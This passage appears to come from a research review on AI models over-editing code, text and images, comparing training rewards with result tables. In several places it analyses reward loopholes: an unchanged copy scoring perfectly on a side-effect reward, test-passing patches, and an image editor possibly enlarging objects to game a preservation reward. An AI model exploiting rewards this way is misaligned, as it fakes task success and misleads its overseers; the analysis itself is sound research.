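In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that ordinary training can cause over-editing. They trained two small code models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correctness, on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing circuits. As training went on, the models fixed more bugs but also changed more of each program. The number of changed lines eventually exceeded 60% of the original's length.

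In one example, a function was meant to round halves away from zero but rounded them towards it. A model trained only for correctness rewrote the whole function and introduced new errors. A model trained with Ke and colleagues' reward, which also depends on edit size, changed the two faulty lines.

That reward gives a failed repair 0 and a working one close to 1:

$$r = 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{d - \bar{d}}{s}\right)$$

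Here *d* is the number of changed lines divided by the length of the broken program, and *d̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of *d* among the working repairs of that program. The function *σ* maps the result to between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the largest possible penalty. With *β* at 0.05, a working repair of average size gets 0.975 and a huge one gets about 0.95, so any working repair scores higher than a failure. When every attempt at a program works, their scores differ only by edit size, so even a small penalty can guide the training.

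These are the results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A repair counts as "narrow" if it passes and changes no more lines than the reference fix:

| Training | Python: passes | Python: narrow | Verilog: passes | Verilog: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

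On Verilog, the share of working repairs that were narrow fell from 64% to 12% when training rewarded only correctness, and rose to 99% with the edit penalty. The 99% is probably inflated, because Ke and colleagues made the training and test bugs in much the same way, from the same collection of programs. On Python, where people wrote the test bugs by hand, 90% of working repairs were narrow.

Ke and colleagues apply the penalty only when enough of the attempts at a program succeed, so that the model doesn't neglect correctness. Their tests give little support for this precaution. With the same small penalty, the results differed by less than half a percentage point between applying it always and applying it only above 80% success. Raising *β* from 0.05 to 0.25 had a larger effect, lowering the pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%.

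Training also has a drawback for anyone who samples several answers. The smaller model's single-attempt pass rate on Python rose from 53.8% to 79.1%, but its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. The trained model probably gives more similar answers, so a user gains less by asking again.

Narrow repairs can also be faster to generate. Some systems speed up editing by using the original code as a draft, which the model checks several tokens at a time. Training with the edit penalty made this method up to 15% faster, while training for correctness alone made it up to 35% slower.

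### Teaching a model what to copy and where to look

Supervised training can do better than it did for Zhu and colleagues. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares each broken program with its corrected version, finds the tokens the two share, and gives those tokens double weight in training. It uses 1,535 such pairs, ordered from small repairs to large ones.

Doubling the weight on unchanged tokens reduces the repair's share of the total weight. If a 40-token function needs one new token, that token carries 1/40 of the weight, or 2.5%, in ordinary training. With double weight on the other 39 tokens, it carries 1/79, or 1.3%. With four times the weight on them, it would carry 0.6%, and the model may learn to copy the function without learning to repair it.

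Tests on Defects4J with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fit this account. With no extra weight, the model solved 8.3% of the bugs and changed an average of 111 characters. At double weight it solved 10.1% and changed 81 characters, and at four times the weight it solved 8.2% and changed 107. However, ignoring the shared tokens altogether also preserved more of the original lines than giving them ordinary weight, which is hard to explain if the extra weight teaches the model to preserve code.

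Asking the untrained model for a minimal change raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.3% but did not reduce the average edit length, which was about 149 characters with the request and 143 without it. Each average covers only the bugs that the method solved, so the averages are based on different sets of programs.

*Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two models in a system called AdaPatcher. The first, a bug locator, reads the program's variables during a failed test and marks suspect lines, and the second writes the repair. The system also used preference training to favour small repairs, but removing this training lowered the share of preserved lines only from 57.2% to 56.8% and slightly raised accuracy. In the training pairs, the preferred repairs were correct and smaller while the others were incorrect and larger, so the model could learn little from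 them about size in particular.

Giving the model the bug locations helped far more. GPT-4o alone solved 62.8% of the test problems and preserved 27.4% of the lines. With bug locations from a much smaller trained model, it solved 67.6% and preserved 48.7%, without any training to make smaller edits. The marked lines serve roughly the same purpose as a locator in procedural graphics.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with AdaPatcher on Defects4J. Their method fixed more bugs (10.1% against 5.9%) and changed fewer characters on average, but AdaPatcher left slightly more lines unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested AdaPatcher's form of preference training on their own data and found that it worked less well than reinforcement learning.

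Zhu and colleagues' supervised training may have failed on unfamiliar bugs because its examples were so uniform. Yang and colleagues used far more varied examples, with repairs that changed from 1 to 119 lines. They also trained only an adapter, which may have protected the model's other abilities. Nobody has compared all these methods on the same model and data, so their rankings are provisional.

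### Rewarding closeness to a goal in text

Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite texts. They kept two of their four attributes, reading difficulty and formality. Each request in training changed one and left the other alone, so here orthogonality measures genuine side effects. The smaller the steering error, the higher the reward. They also tried rewarding only one component of the error:

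| What the reward measured | Mean steering error | Mean miscalibration | Mean orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training with the full steering error brought texts much closer to their goals, but it didn't reduce the share of movement in unrequested directions. The texts that the untrained model copied unchanged lowered its average share. Without those copies, the average would have been about 0.17, so the trained model, which no longer copied texts, did no worse proportionally. But the trained model also moved texts further, so the same share meant larger side effects.

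When the reward measured only miscalibration, it did not penalize changes to the other attribute, and orthogonality rose to 0.366. Miscalibration was also worse than with the full reward. Chang and colleagues conjecture that a one-part reward scores too many different rewrites as equally good, which may encourage overfitting.

The orthogonality reward had a more obvious flaw because it gave a perfect score to any movement straight along the requested line, even if the text went much too far or in the opposite direction. Copying every text unchanged would have given a miscalibration of 1, so the average of 1.463 means that the model often went too far or in the opposite direction.

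Copying would have earned a perfect score on this reward too. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.3 harder to read. A rewrite that gets the difficulty exactly right but adds 0.1 of formality has an orthogonality of 0.32 and a steering error of 0.1. An unchanged copy has an orthogonality of zero and a steering error of 0.3. The copy therefore scores better if the reward is for low orthogonality, and the rewrite scores better if it is for low steering error. Any penalty for side effects has this loophole unless the reward also includes something that an unchanged copy fails. For code, Zhu and colleagues' tests serve this purpose because an unchanged copy of the broken function fails them.

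Before training, models had more trouble moving two attributes in opposite directions, such as making a text more formal but easier to read, than moving them together. Training nearly closed this gap, but mostly by making the models worse at moving attributes together. Average orthogonality, where lower is better, improved only from 0.330 to 0.317 for opposite directions and worsened from 0.216 to 0.322 for the same direction. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign of better independent control.

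The reward also did not depend on how much of the writer's wording the model kept. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the overlap between original and rewrite fell from 0.86 before training to 0.53 after. The trained model hit its targets more accurately by replacing much more of the text. Someone who wanted a slightly more formal letter in her own words might prefer the untrained model.

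### Separate rewards for the edit and the background

Image editors face a similar conflict, and Xu and colleagues address it with a method called Edit-GRPO. It rewards the edited region and the rest of the picture separately:

1. The editor makes several versions of the requested edit.
2. A language model works out from the instruction which object to change, and a segmentation model outlines that object in the original picture and in each edited one. The two outlines together form the region that may change, so it covers both removed and added objects.
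3. A vision model scores how well each version follows the instruction, and an automatic measure checks whether the picture changed in the direction the words describe.
4. Outside the region, software compares pixels, structure and visual features with those of the original.
5. Training ranks the versions separately on the edit and on preservation. The edit score adjusts only how the model draws the region, and the preservation score adjusts only how it draws the rest.

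Xu and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1 Kontext, alongside simpler rewards and Edit-R1, an earlier method whose reward comes from judging the whole picture:

| Training | Unchanged pixels outside the edit | Overall editing score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 6.04 |
| Edit-R1 | 52.0% | 6.84 |
| Edit reward only | 52.5% | 6.44 |
| Preservation reward only | 64.1% | 5.09 |
| Both rewards added together | 57.9% | 6.15 |
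| Both rewards, kept separate | 60.3% | 6.34 |

Rewarding only preservation made the model edit less, which is a milder form of copying. Keeping the rewards separate improved both scores, although Edit-R1 still produced the best edits. With Qwen-Image-Edit, the same method raised the editing score from 7.70 to 7.83 and the share of pixels outside the edit that stayed unchanged from 56.7% to 63.0%, so more than a third of those pixels still changed.

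Most of the gain in unchanged pixels came from the pixel comparison. Since the training reward and the test both count small differences between pixels, some of the improvement may be invisible to people. The reward also penalises entailed changes outside the outline, such as removing a gull's reflection along with the gull. Because the outline includes the edited object wherever the model puts it, a model might also exploit the reward by drawing a larger lamp than necessary, which leaves less background to preserve. Xu and colleagues report neither seeing this nor checking for it.

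### Why ordinary training might cause over-editing

Rewards that ignore the size of an edit can make over-editing worse, as Ke and colleagues showed for code. Training FLUX and Qwen-Image-Edit with Edit-R1 had a similar effect on images. In both cases, researchers measured the same models before and after training. This is much better evidence than comparing different companies' models, which differ in many other ways.

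The cause is less clear. Rewarding a model for passing tests does not directly encourage large rewrites, so something must make them easier to find or more likely to pass. Dai and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from examples of writing code to match a description, so they repair a program by writing it again. Ke and colleagues' training tasks included a description of what each program should do, so their models could have solved many of the tasks without locating the bug. One could test this explanation by repeating the training without the descriptions.

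Defensive checks may have another cause. If hidden tests occasionally include an empty list, a check for empty lists sometimes earns a reward and is rarely penalized. A model trained on many such tasks could learn to add checks everywhere. This would explain why such checks are so common among the largest rewrites by GPT-5.5, but no study cited here tested it.

Human and AI judges may also reward fuller or more polished answers, especially if they don't see the original. The Edit-R1 results show that a judge's approval of edited pictures can rise while preservation falls, but for text and code this explanation is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by collecting preferences for the same edits from two groups of judges, marking the changes for only one group, and training a copy of the same model on each group's preferences.

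None of these studies shows which part of training accounts for the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the code tests. Supervised training on other people's repairs is not an obvious cause, since in Yang and colleagues' tests it reduced DeepSeek-Coder's average edit from 143 characters to 94, even without extra weight on the shared tokens.

### Requests with no answer key

These methods all rely on information that is missing from most everyday requests:

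| Method | What the training needs | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' reward | Tests and a known small repair | Penalises valid longer repairs |
| Ke and colleagues' reward | Tests and the original program | Favours a small patch that only satisfies the tests |
| Yang and colleagues' weighting | A corrected version of each program | Treats one correction as the only good one |
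| Chang and colleagues' reward | A formula for each attribute | Ignores anything the formulas don't measure |
| Xu and colleagues' reward | An outline of the edited region | Penalises entailed changes outside the outline |

In Zhu and colleagues' reward for code, the known repair reduces the edit distance of every working repair of a program by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which of them scores best. But it matters when the necessary change is large. If a correct edit must alter 40% of a function, a reward without the known repair would give even a perfect edit 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which is lower than the score for a failure. Ke and colleagues avoid this by comparing each working repair only with others for the same program.

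Tests are harder to do without. A contract doesn't have any, and the four text attributes barely reflect a change like "best efforts". One solution is to plant changes in finished documents, as Zhu and colleagues did with programs. Software could take a contract with payment due on 15 March, change the date to 1 March, adjust everything that depends on it, and prompt the model to restore the original date. The original contract would then be the answer key, including for the dependent changes to interest and reminders. This works for dates, names and grammar, but not for "make this friendlier", which has many good answers and no original to restore.

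Too much training on narrow edits could also make a model change too little when someone asks for a broad one. None of the code studies tested this. Zhu and colleagues' model could still write programs from scratch on LiveCodeBench, but that doesn't show it would reorganise an existing program when asked. The image results are mildly reassuring. On requests to change a picture's whole style, FLUX.1 Kontext's score went from 4.42 to 4.35 out of 5 after Edit-GRPO training, and Qwen-Image-Edit's went from 4.81 to 4.85.
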